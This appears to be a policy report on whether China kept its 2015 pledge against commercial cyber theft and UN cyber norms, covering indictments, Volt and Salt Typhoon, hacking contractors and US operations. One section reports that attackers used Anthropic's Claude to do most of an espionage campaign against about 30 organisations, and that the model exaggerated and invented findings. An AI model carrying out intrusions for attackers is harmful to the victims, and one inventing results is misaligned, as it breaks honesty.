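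The last explanation is that intrusions fell less than they appeared to. Segal believes commercial spying moved from the PLA to units connected with the Ministry of State Security, which are better at hiding. FireEye found no coordinated change in methods among its 72 groups. One of them used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016, so not every group was becoming stealthier. But FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and its data might have missed a skilled new team at the ministry.

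Exposure and the criminal charges are the most likely causes of the early decline, perhaps with help from Xi's campaign against corruption, and the sanctions threat probably sped it up. The effect of the promise itself is impossible to isolate because the sanctions threat also produced the promise. The promise may have given Xi a public reason to keep the PLA out of commercial theft. A better test would need counts of commercial theft alone, broken down by agency and by the victim's country, which nobody has published.

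### The charges since the promise

In November 2017 American prosecutors unsealed charges against three employees of Boyusec, a security firm in Guangzhou, for stealing from Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of satellite-navigation equipment. The prosecutors stressed that the Trimble technology "had no military applications". This looks like an effort to show that the theft had the commercial intent that the promise prohibited. But the charges also accused the defendants of seeking private financial gain, and outside analysts, rather than the prosecutors, had tied the firm to the Ministry of State Security.

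Chinese responsibility is much clearer in charges from October 2018, which name two of the ministry's intelligence officers. The officers allegedly directed hackers and company insiders to steal the design of a commercial jet engine while a Chinese state-owned company was trying to develop its own. The case shows what the ministry had been willing to do for a Chinese company. USTR presents it as proof of continuing theft, but according to the indictment the hacking ended in May 2015, four months before the promise, so the case cannot show a breach.

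In December 2018 the United States charged two members of APT10, a group that had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach those firms. Britain blamed the Ministry of State Security for the campaign the same day. The UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign* accuses parts of the Chinese government of failing to uphold the 2015 promise to Britain. British analysts were almost certain that APT10 was responsible, and thought it "highly likely" both that the group worked for the ministry and that it used its access for commercial espionage. The campaign broke the promise only if both "highly likely" judgements are right. According to Courthouse News, the group's American targets also included NASA and the navy, so it was also doing the kind of spying that the promise allowed.

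The most complete allegation came in July 2021, when American prosecutors charged a hacker and three officers from the ministry's Hainan branch over a campaign that ran until 2018. They alleged that much of the stolen information was of economic benefit to Chinese companies.

| Case | When the hacking took place | Link to the government | Sign of commercial intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyusec | 2011 to May 2017 | Outside analysts tie the firm to the ministry | Technology with no military use |
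| Jet engine | 2010 to May 2015 | Two ministry officers charged | A state-owned company was developing a similar engine |
| APT10 | About twelve years, up to 2018 | Ministry, according to Britain and the United States | Trade secrets among the targets, along with government data |
| Hainan | 2011 to 2018 | Three ministry officers charged | Alleged benefit to Chinese companies |

Other accusations are less useful. In October 2018 the United States accused a Chinese intelligence officer of trying to steal aviation secrets by recruiting companies' employees, but the promise does not cover that kind of human spying. Charges in February 2020 over the theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax have the same weakness as the Marriott case. The Australian-led review in The Strategist found China clearly or probably in breach of its promises to the United States, Germany and Australia, but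 the public evidence it summarizes is uneven. For Germany it cites a survey of losses from cyber espionage in general. One of its Australian examples predates Australia's agreement, and the other is an attack on a university.

China denies all of this. When Australian media reported a surge in thefts in November 2018, Foreign Ministry spokesman Geng Shuang called the report "without foundation in fact", according to GPS Daily's *Surge in China theft of Australia company secrets*. Two months earlier, the Chinese government had published a 71-page paper rejecting the American trade investigation.

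American officials have kept up the accusation. In May 2024 USTR concluded that China had become more aggressive in acquiring foreign technology, "particularly through cyber intrusions and cybertheft". In December 2025 ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy, included Xi's Seattle statement in a list of broken promises that it submitted to USTR. Neither the USTR finding nor the ITIF submission identifies who benefited from a particular theft. The Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure have since received more attention, but they are a separate issue because the 2015 promise covers only the theft of business secrets.

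### Whether China broke the promise

In November 2018 the US attorney general, Jeff Sessions, said China had "obviously" not kept its commitment. Seven months earlier, in the article for The Strategist, Kania had found few blatant violations. The two statements can be reconciled, because Kania was asking how many violations the public evidence could prove, while Sessions was asserting that at least some had happened. Kania also wrote before the APT10 and Hainan charges, and Sessions could draw on secret intelligence.

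The American trade investigation of March 2018 does not settle whether China kept its promise, because it applied a different test. According to President Donald Trump's memorandum in the Federal Register (2018), it found that China's intrusions supported the country's strategic goals, including "military modernization, and economic development". The promise allows theft for military purposes. The US Trade Representative had to show that Chinese policy was unreasonable and harmed American commerce, which it could do without proving whom each theft was meant to help.

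To prove a breach, an accuser must show that Chinese officials ordered the theft or knew about it, that the hackers took business secrets, and that the purpose was to help a company compete. Investigators can often establish the first two from malware, network records and intercepted messages. In the jet engine case, prosecutors quoted a message in which one intelligence officer told another about delivering "the horse", malware meant for a French company's computers. Such messages are excellent evidence of state direction, but they do not show what happened to the design afterward.

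Direct proof of intent would be an order naming the company meant to benefit, or a record of officials giving that company the stolen files. A rival product that copies the stolen design is weaker evidence, because the company might have got the design some other way. FireEye acknowledged that it could not firmly classify thefts of technology such as navigation software without seeing how the thieves used the data. Intelligence agencies may sometimes see how the data was used, but publishing the evidence would show China how they were watching.

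China's broad idea of national security makes the test harder still. Goldsmith and Williams note that China's National Security Law, adopted less than three months before the promise, explicitly includes economic security. Beijing could therefore call almost any useful theft a matter of security. That defence is weak because the promise contains no exception for national security. It forbids theft intended to give companies an advantage, and a government that steals an engine design for a state-owned manufacturer has that intent even if it considers the manufacturer vital to the nation. The defence is stronger when the PLA is the first recipient and a company benefits later, since the text does not address thefts with two purposes.

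China probably broke the promise, and most of the evidence points to the Ministry of State Security. The British and American accusations are consistent with each other, the targets included industries that China had chosen to develop, and the ministry had allegedly stolen for a state-owned company before. This conclusion is not certain, because the governments making the accusations have published little about where the stolen secrets went. The promise was absolute, so the lower volume of hacking after 2015 does not amount to compliance, though it did matter to the companies that were spared.

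### Wording, monitoring and penalties

The precise wording helped China's critics, since the Boyusec prosecutors could match its terms and Britain could cite it as a commitment. But the most important test was whether a hack was meant for commercial gain, and the best evidence of that is in the files of the government under suspicion. A promise not to hack certain kinds of company for any reason would have been much easier to check. The United States had little interest in one because it would have restricted American spies too. Compliance was hard to check partly because both sides wanted to exempt spying for other purposes.

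The agreement had almost no monitoring. It set up a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue to review how quickly and how well each side answered requests for help with malicious activity, and a hotline for disputes. Nobody had authority to decide whether a theft had broken the promise. The White House named four Chinese bodies that would take part, including the Ministry of State Security but not the PLA, whose officers the Americans had charged the year before.

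The duty to answer requests was easy to check because doing so did not require guessing at motives, and China seems to have failed it in the Boyusec case. A Justice Department spokesperson said that the United States had asked for help in stopping the firm and received "no meaningful response". China could still deny a breach, since under the agreement timely responses only "should be provided" and cooperation is subject to each country's laws. Still, the dialogue was set up to discuss this kind of failure.

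Penalties seem to have mattered most while they were still a threat. Carnegie Endowment (2019) contrasts Goldsmith and Williams, who think criminal charges failed to deter Chinese theft, with Carlin, who defends them as one tool among several. The timing suggests a way to reconcile these views. The 2014 charges were a shock, and a credible threat of sanctions followed within a year. The 2017 and 2018 charges named people who would probably never stand trial, and no comparable threat followed. As of December 2018, the United States had used its cyber sanctions over hacking by Iran, North Korea and Russia, but never against China for commercial theft. The Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, reportedly blocked a proposal to impose them over APT10 because he feared harming the trade talks.

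In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, a much heavier penalty than the sanctions it had threatened in 2015. But the tariffs were also a response to complaints about investment rules, licensing and the purchase of American companies, and Trump often linked them to the trade deficit, so China could not have expected to avoid them just by ending commercial hacking. In 2015, by contrast, it could reasonably expect a promise and some visible restraint to prevent the sanctions, and it offered both for a time.

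## UN cyber norms and intrusions into critical infrastructure

Three months before Xi's promise on commercial theft, a Chinese expert at the United Nations agreed with 19 others on norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The norms cover the power grids, water systems and telephone networks that Western governments say Chinese hackers have since entered. Few of these intrusions clearly violate the norms, because the norms forbid damaging infrastructure, and the hackers seem to have only spied or waited inside the systems.

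### What China accepted in 2015

The experts recommended eleven "voluntary, non-binding" norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Four of them bear on the accusations against China:

- **Critical infrastructure.** A state should not carry out or knowingly support digital activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" if it "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its service to the public.
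- **Territory.** A state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts.
- **Requests for help.** A state should respond to appropriate requests to curb malicious activity that comes from its territory and targets another state's infrastructure.
- **Supply chains.** As well as protecting the supply chain, states should try to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions".

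The United Nations report puts the rule against using proxies for internationally wrongful acts in its section on international law, not among the eleven norms, and words it as "must not" rather than "should not". A government that hires a contractor to spy violates the rule only if the spying itself breaks international law.

The summary of the UN experts' report omits the infrastructure norm's reference to international law, which makes the norm look broader than it is. The experts also wrote that the norms do not restrict conduct "otherwise consistent with international law". Governments have mostly avoided making espionage illegal under international law, so the norms leave a great deal of hacking unrestricted.

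The United States wanted the infrastructure norms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. China accepted them anyway, and later in 2015 it and the other members of the General Assembly agreed by consensus to be guided by the GGE's report.

### The failure of 2017 and the reports of 2021

The next UN cyber expert group, which had 25 members and again included China, ended in June 2017 without a report because its members could not agree on a passage about self-defence, countermeasures and international humanitarian law. Cuba's expert objected publicly that such language would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The American expert, Michele Markoff, accused unnamed participants of wanting to act without limits.

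According to most accounts, China and Russia sided with Cuba. China had long worried that applying the law of armed conflict to cyberspace would make cyberwar look legitimate, but it published no explanation like Cuba's, so its exact role in the failure is uncertain. The dispute was about law, not the eleven norms, which remained in place. It still mattered for the infrastructure norm, whose scope depends on that law.

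By January 2021, only three of the six expert groups that governments had set up since 2003 had produced consensus reports, according to a draft report by the United Nations (2021).

Within months, two more UN groups adopted reports, a working group open to all members in March 2021 and an expert group that included China in May. The expert group's report, the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), explains each norm at length. It lists energy, water, transport and telecommunications as examples of critical infrastructure, and leaves each state to decide what else is critical. It encourages governments to ensure that operations that "may impact" another country's infrastructure are consistent with the norm and subject to review. It also suggests national measures against hidden functions and the exploitation of software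 flaws, including in critical infrastructure.

In July 2025 China joined a consensus that reaffirmed the eleven norms and the earlier reports, according to the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report*. By then Western governments had been accusing China for two years of infiltrating American infrastructure. If the accusations are right, China endorsed the norms again while the intrusions continued, so it either saw no conflict between the two or was willing to accept one.

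### The UN process in 2026

The July 2025 agreement also created a permanent UN forum on cyber security, which Meyer (2026) describes in *Global Cyber Security* as the first of its kind. The forum's organizational meeting in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would help run its working groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*.

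At the first full session in July, China argued mostly about procedure. The machine transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), shows several states, including South Korea and Germany, proposing that the first working group discuss the protection of critical infrastructure. China objected to letting the chair choose topics by how much support they had, which it said would turn consensus "into a certain kind of voting", but it did not object to this topic. If states could not agree on a list, it said, each should be free to raise the questions it thought important. Germany considers appointing facilitators the chair's prerogative, but China said this required consensus. China also opposed a wider role for non-governmental organisations.

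NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia used the session to call for legally binding agreements. Smaller states were more interested in implementing what already exists. Kiribati's delegate asked the forum to "consolidate before we expand". Global Partners Digital (2026) warns that progress will be slow if members treat consensus as unanimity, and China's position in July came close to treating it that way. The working groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026.

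### What China wanted instead

China and Russia had proposed different rules before the 2015 norms. They sent the General Assembly a code of conduct for information security in 2011 and revised it in January 2015 with four Central Asian states. Under the code, governments would refrain from using digital technology to interfere in other countries' internal affairs or undermine their political, economic and social stability. The 2015 expert group noted the proposal but did not adopt it.

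The code rests on the idea of cyber sovereignty, which Xi has promoted since the mid-2010s. Under this principle, each government has authority over networks and online content in its territory, and other governments should respect its choices. Maurer describes an American-led camp that preferred voluntary norms and wanted companies and civil society to help run the internet. Western governments feared that the code would treat foreign news and political speech as attacks on stability and give censorship UN approval.

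In September 2020 Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced a Global Initiative on Data Security, a month after the United States began a campaign to keep Chinese companies out of its telephone networks and app stores. The initiative is stricter on espionage than the UN norms. In it, China called on states to oppose mass surveillance of other states and the theft of important data from their critical infrastructure, and on companies not to build back doors into their products. The initiative is not binding, but China chose the wording, so it is a fair standard for China's own conduct.

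China also supported the UN convention against cybercrime, which Russia had campaigned for. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and China signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. The parties must make hacking a crime and help each other collect electronic evidence. The convention is aimed at criminals and does not regulate a state's own intelligence agencies. A foreign government could use it to ask China for evidence about a company that sells hacking services, but China could refuse on grounds of sovereignty or security.

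### Volt Typhoon

Microsoft named the group Volt Typhoon in May 2023, when the United States and its four closest intelligence partners issued a joint warning about it. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021. The hackers entered organisations on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with American bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan. The victims included organisations in communications, utilities, transport, shipping and government. Microsoft assessed with "medium confidence" that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

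In February 2024 the same governments went further, assessing that the hackers wanted to position themselves for "disruptive or destructive cyberattacks" on American infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict, as quoted in Doshi's (2025) testimony to Congress. Gaining and keeping hidden access to a network so that it can be disrupted later is called prepositioning. The governments also said that the group had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

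In early 2024, American authorities broke up a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon was using, but the campaign continued. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecoms company Lumen, traced a more elusive operation back to late 2023. The lab notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors, telecoms companies, and water, energy, rail, aviation and emergency services. In *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, DiMolfetta (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the intrusions affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

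The count of "hundreds" of victims is approximate. The lead researcher, Michael Horka, warned that his team had not seen everything, so there may be more. But the count also includes universities and IT firms, and the hackers used some victims' equipment mainly to reach others, so it is unclear how many power or water companies the group could have disrupted.

None of these accounts reports that Volt Typhoon cut off a service. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026) reports that hackers backed by Iran did so in the summer of 2026, when water utilities in several American states lost control of equipment and then lost pressure. The infrastructure norm plainly covers those attacks.

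The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* describes source code and training files for Expedition Cloud, a platform on which attackers can practise against replicas of neighbouring countries' systems. The files are evidence of preparation, but they do not identify the Chinese authority behind the platform. Nor do they show that anyone used the training in a real intrusion, and armies rehearse many operations that they never carry out.

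### Salt Typhoon

The Salt Typhoon hacking campaign became public in the autumn of 2024. Its hackers entered hundreds of companies, including AT&T, Verizon, Viasat, Charter and Windstream, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior American officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). T-Mobile limited the damage because four of its staff found a compromised system early and cut the system's cable at a data centre. The security company Silent Push says the campaign affected more than 80 countries.

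CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* says that two years later Washington cannot be sure the hackers have gone. It also says that China has compromised systems police use for wiretapping. Stanford FSI's *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* concludes that officials will almost certainly never learn how much the hackers could listen to.

Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) describes a wide consensus that the Chinese government was responsible for the intrusions, with links to the Ministry of State Security. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries named three Chinese companies that they said had supplied the ministry and the PLA.

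A year later, a bipartisan report from the US House of Representatives found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and connections in the United States after regulators restricted them, and that one carrier's network appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). This evidence is weaker because carriers pass along traffic for millions of unrelated users, so little can be inferred about what the company knew.

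Salt Typhoon is a large operation of a familiar kind. War on the Rocks compares it to China's 2015 theft of American government personnel records and Russia's 2020 SolarWinds operation, but calls Volt Typhoon "a different sort of breach entirely". RUSI's *Typhoons in Cyberspace* agrees, and describes China's move from stealing information to preparing disruption as the biggest change in the field in over a decade.

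### Hackers for hire

In February 2024 somebody posted hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai security company, on GitHub. The files included chat logs, sales presentations and lists of targets. Hotham and Teng (2024) found what looked like lists of Thai and British government departments, and an argument about pay between an employee and a supervisor. Zheng and Gao (2024) report that other files appeared to describe successful attacks on foreign governments and on NATO's secretary general.

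Nobody has established who leaked the files. John Hultquist of Google's Mandiant division told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that it could have been a rival intelligence service, an unhappy insider or a competitor. He also said the data pointed to the Ministry of State Security and the PLA as clients. The files are probably authentic, since two employees confirmed the leak to the Associated Press and said Chinese police were investigating.

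In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight people from i-Soon and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. They alleged that the company billed Chinese agencies about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. Agencies ordered some of this work, but i-Soon also chose victims itself and then looked for a buyer. The second arrangement makes it easier for officials to deny that they directed a particular intrusion.

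The newest contractor case is larger. On 26 August 2026, the FBI, NSA and CNMF issued a warning, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), about a group that works for a private company in Nanjing. Its customers included the Ministry of State Security and the PLA, according to court documents cited by The Washington Times (2026). Its targets included the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA and the Energy Department, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chinese hackers targeted NASA, Senate, Federal Reserve, and others, Justice Department says*. Leong (2026), in *FBI Seizes Chinese Hacker Platforms That Targeted NASA And The Senate*, says the activity lasted almost eight years. The FBI seized two internet domains that the group's tools depended on. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, expects China to carry on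 because such tools are too useful to give up.

Contractors also collect information that could help with sabotage. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* describes files from Knownsec, another Chinese security company, that include a "Critical Infrastructure Target Library" of foreign organisations. This is weaker evidence than i-Soon's sales records, because DomainTools sells security services and because defenders and researchers can also use a catalogue of systems visible from the internet.

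### The AI-assisted campaign

In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a group had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and closed the group's accounts over the following ten days. It said that the attackers succeeded in a few cases and that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, but exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them.

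Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It could see the attackers' instructions to the model, which gave it unusually direct evidence of what they did. But it did not publish the evidence connecting them to the Chinese government, and outsiders do not have its records. Anthropic also supports tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. Because the finding suited its policy views, a second source would be useful, though this is no reason to think the finding is false.

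### Which norm each case touches

| Case | Alleged conduct | Closest UN rule | Does the rule forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon | Hidden access to infrastructure, apparently for later disruption | Critical infrastructure | Disputed, since nobody has reported damage |
| Salt Typhoon | Spying through telecoms networks | Critical infrastructure | Probably not, since the networks kept working |
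| i-Soon and QTFY | Spying by private companies for state agencies | Proxies | Only if the spying violates international law |
| Expedition Cloud | Practice on replicas | Critical infrastructure | No, since practice enters no foreign network |
| AI-assisted campaign | Spying on about 30 organisations | None that deals with espionage | Probably not |

Salt Typhoon is the case most often wrongly called a violation of the UN norm on critical infrastructure. The 2021 report lists telecommunications as critical infrastructure, but the norm protects the service, not the secrecy of calls. The campaign looks much worse by the standard of China's own data security initiative. Whoever ran it took important data from another country's infrastructure and could monitor a large population, and China had asked all states to oppose both. If the Ministry of State Security was responsible, China acted against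 its own initiative without breaking the UN norm.

The AI-assisted campaign might fall under the 2015 promise on commercial theft if the attackers wanted chemical or software secrets for Chinese companies, but Anthropic did not say they did.

### Whether unused access violates the infrastructure norm

Volt Typhoon is a hard case because the norm concerns harm to critical infrastructure, and the intrusions have not yet caused that harm. Critics of China point first to the choice of targets. Anne Neuberger, then a senior White House official, argued in early 2024 that the intrusions could not be espionage, because water companies and civilian airports hold little that a spy would want. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, likewise say that the goal is "not simply espionage" and that dormant access gives China leverage in peacetime. By this reasoning, preparing to damage infrastructure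 is wrong even before any damage occurs.

The critics can also point to the 2021 commentary, whose phrase "may impact" covers operations that only put infrastructure at risk. Hidden access to a water company's controls also serves much the same purpose as the hidden functions that the commentary recommends governments prohibit. China's own doctrine supports the critics too, because a government that claims full authority over the networks in its territory cannot easily argue that states may enter each other's networks.

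The text supports the opposite reading, that intrusion alone does not breach the norm. It covers activity that "damages" critical infrastructure or "impairs" its operation, and an electricity company with an intruder in its network still delivers electricity. The experts could have written a norm against gaining access or preparing an attack, but did not. The commentary makes only suggestions, and its advice on hidden functions concerns steps each government might take domestically. Even the passage on operations that "may impact" infrastructure calls only for consistency with the norm, which forbids damage and impairment.

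A second argument in China's defence is that observers cannot tell an intruder's purpose from the access alone. A hacker with the access needed to open a valve can also copy the plant's plans, and China-US Focus observes that international law does not adequately distinguish entering a system from destroying it. Some of the targets also have military value. A port or power station on Guam that serves American bases might be a lawful target in a war, and planning to strike a lawful target is not a crime in peacetime.

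The bridge comparison is less decisive than it looks because network access, unlike explosives, has several uses. This objection is strongest when the target is a defence contractor or a telephone company, and weakest for a small water utility, where access has no obvious second use. The European research organisation interface describes Volt Typhoon as more aggressive than political espionage but below the threshold of armed conflict. It adds that a victim may not be legally free to retaliate with coercive measures.

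Prepositioning is best read as defeating the purpose of the norm without clearly violating its wording. China's promise was too narrow to cover the conduct, as was every other UN member's, because they all endorsed the same text. If the hackers used their access to cut off water or power in peacetime, they would clearly violate the norm.

### Denials, counter-accusations and a private remark

China denies hacking anyone. When asked about i-Soon in 2024, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the ministry was "not aware" of the case and that China opposes all cyberattacks. Later that year, the FBI announced that it had disrupted a network run by a Chinese contractor. According to WebJosh's *FBI says it has disrupted major Chinese hacking operation*, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "groundless" and accused the United States of hacking China. "Not aware" is a weaker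 answer than "groundless", and it could even be true of diplomats whom the intelligence services tell very little.

In three reports in 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang, and that American agencies had invented the link to Beijing to win bigger budgets and keep their surveillance powers. The main technical evidence was an overlap between internet addresses connected to Volt Typhoon and to the gang. This evidence is weak, because criminals and spies often pass through the same hijacked machines. The explanation also does not account for hackers who stay in a water company's network for years without asking for money.

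China's accusations against the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, are more substantial. In 2022 the same centre and the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. They cited tools that matched NSA software leaked in 2016, and said the attackers' working hours fitted an American office week. Outsiders can compare the tools with the leaked ones, which makes this better evidence than a bare assertion, but anyone could have copied the tools after the leak. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA employees and accused them of attacks connected with the Asian Winter Games, but published little that would let others check the identification.

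In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking, since 2022, the centre that keeps China's official time, on which the country's finance, power and communications depend. The ministry alleged that the intruders had tried to secure the ability to sabotage the timing system later. The accusation may well be true, and the American embassy did not address it directly. But it weakens the best defence of Volt Typhoon, which is that such intrusions are ordinary espionage. Beijing cannot consistently make that defence while condemning the Americans for seeking hidden access for later sabotage.

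The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, had linked the infrastructure intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remark was indirect and somewhat ambiguous, and the Americans present took it as both an admission and a warning. It is the nearest thing to an admission from China, but the account comes from unnamed people on the American side, and China has never publicly confirmed it.

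If the Americans understood the remark correctly, it also affects the legal argument. The UN Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it, and access to infrastructure is easier to call a threat once a diplomat has linked it to Taiwan than when it is kept secret.

### How strong the attribution is

To attribute a cyberattack, investigators must judge separately who carried it out, who employed the attackers and what the employer wanted. They are usually most certain about who carried it out and least certain about what the employer wanted. A group of UN experts warned in 2015 that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. A second group added in 2021 that a victim should also weigh the incident's scale, context and effects and support its conclusions with facts, but no UN body rules on whether a victim has done so.

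The i-Soon case is the easiest for outsiders to examine, because anyone who reads Chinese can study the files and compare them with company registers and the later indictment. In the QTFY case, the FBI's court documents name the company and its customers, and the network operator Lumen has published its own investigation, *The Infrastructure Quartermaster*. Lumen shared information with the American authorities, so the two accounts are not entirely independent.

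Outsiders can check some of the technical evidence on the two Typhoons. A company can search its own network for the signs of intrusion that governments publish, and security firms with different customers can check whether they find the same group. But the link between a group and a particular agency often rests on intercepted messages and human sources, which stay secret, so readers cannot test claims such as CSIS's attribution of Volt Typhoon to military hackers.

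The number of governments making the accusation adds some confidence that it is true. In April 2026, agencies from ten countries, including Germany, Japan, Spain and Sweden, warned about the covert networks that Volt Typhoon and another Chinese group used, according to The Washington Times. Allies share intelligence, so some of these agencies may have relied on American findings rather than their own investigations. But several of the governments had commercial reasons to keep quiet, since they trade heavily with China.

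The evidence that the Chinese state is behind Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon is strong, though much of it depends on trusting the accusers. Analysts infer Volt Typhoon's purpose from its choice of targets, its patience and its apparent lack of interest in data or money. That inference is good, and firmer than it was in 2023, when Microsoft claimed only medium confidence. The public case is weakest for the AI-assisted campaign, because a single company holds the evidence.

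The use of contractors makes it harder to hold a state legally responsible for hacking. Under international law, a state is responsible for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, so a company that steals data and then looks for a buyer may fall outside the rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) quotes the agencies' description of the covert networks as "low-cost, low-risk, deniable". The UN norms are somewhat broader because they also cover activity that a state "knowingly" supports, and an agency that regularly buys stolen email accounts would find it hard to deny knowing where they came from.

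## How China compares with other powers and with its own record on other treaties

China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would cover almost nothing, and its agencies have probably stolen business secrets that China promised not to steal. Whether this makes China unusual depends on how other powers behave and how well China has kept its promises in other fields.

### Other powers on autonomous weapons

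The United States and Russia have resisted new rules on LAWS more openly than China has. Both voted against the General Assembly resolution of November 2025, on which China abstained. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that they opposed two resolutions calling for closer international scrutiny of military AI on the same day. A United Nations summary of the 2024 vote on the LAWS resolution lists only Belarus, North Korea and Russia as opponents, so the United States turned against the resolution within a year, after Trump returned to office. China abstained both before and after that change.

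The United States and Russia did most to keep treaty negotiations off the agenda at the Review Conference in November 2026. The United States wanted five more years of talks, and only on a non-binding agreement, according to Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the news agency's reporting. At a United Nations meeting in September, its delegate had already asked for more annual sessions and for subgroups on legal and technical questions. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It then held up the first day of the November conference with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

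On the opening day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that Israel shared the American and Russian view that existing humanitarian law is enough. According to Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* (2026), all three considered the demands for a treaty premature and excessive. Few other states opposed a binding instrument. The director of Stop Killer Robots, quoted by Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, put the total at about a dozen.

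Britain and France are harder to classify. In September 2025, France and 41 other states declared the draft elements ready for negotiation, but Britain did not join them, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36. A year later, Britain asked for a mandate with "broad support" without saying whether it should be a mandate to negotiate. France said it could be, but offered to accept any mandate that won consensus. At the conference itself, both preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's second-hand summary. France could prefer this and still want negotiations, since states can negotiate a non-binding text.

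China's request for a mandate acceptable to all puts it close to Britain and France and some distance from Russia. But the United States and Russia were at least candid. Washington has refused to promise a ban on autonomous weapons, so it can't be accused of breaking such a promise. China has supported a ban since 2018, so critics can examine the gap between what it says and what it does.

China was also not the first country to define autonomy very narrowly. British military doctrine from 2011 reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's broader intent, which no weapon could do. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition differed from those used by most other governments.

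Other armed forces have also been building such weapons for years. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, citing the size of China's forces as the reason. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects, without an operator's approval. Israel sold the Harpy to several countries, including China. A Norinco spokesperson's idea of drones that home in on radars is therefore old, and the PLA probably first encountered it in an Israeli product.

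### American operations in foreign networks

No government publishes a list of its intrusions, so outsiders know about American hacking from leaks, technical analysis, anonymous officials and occasional claims of credit. This evidence is uneven in much the same way as the evidence against China.

The most thoroughly studied case is Stuxnet, a program that wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Security researchers worked out what it did from its code. In 2012 The New York Times reported, citing current and former officials, that the United States and Israel had created it. Neither government has formally admitted this, but few specialists doubt it. Stuxnet came before the UN norms of 2015, so it could not violate them, but it shows that the United States was willing to damage another country's industrial equipment in peacetime.

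Trump has confirmed a much milder operation. In 2020 he told The Washington Post that he had authorized a cyberattack on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread propaganda on social media. American hackers reportedly cut off its internet access on the day of the 2018 congressional elections. The president's admission is strong evidence that the United States carried out the attack, but the target was not critical infrastructure.

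The nearest American counterpart to Volt Typhoon is an alleged operation against Russia's power grid. The New York Times reported in June 2019 that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code inside the grid, partly as a warning and partly to prepare for a conflict. The newspaper relied on unnamed officials, and Trump said the story was untrue. If the story was accurate, the United States did what it accuses China of doing, four years after both countries accepted the norm on critical infrastructure.

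The United States may have gone further than gaining access in January 2026, when its forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Trump said afterwards that the lights in the city had largely gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". He did not say whether he meant hacking, and bombs or sabotage can also cut power. Many international lawyers considered the raid a breach of the UN Charter. If they are right, and if hackers did cause the blackout, the cyberattack fits the norm's wording better than anything known about Volt Typhoon, because people lost a service.

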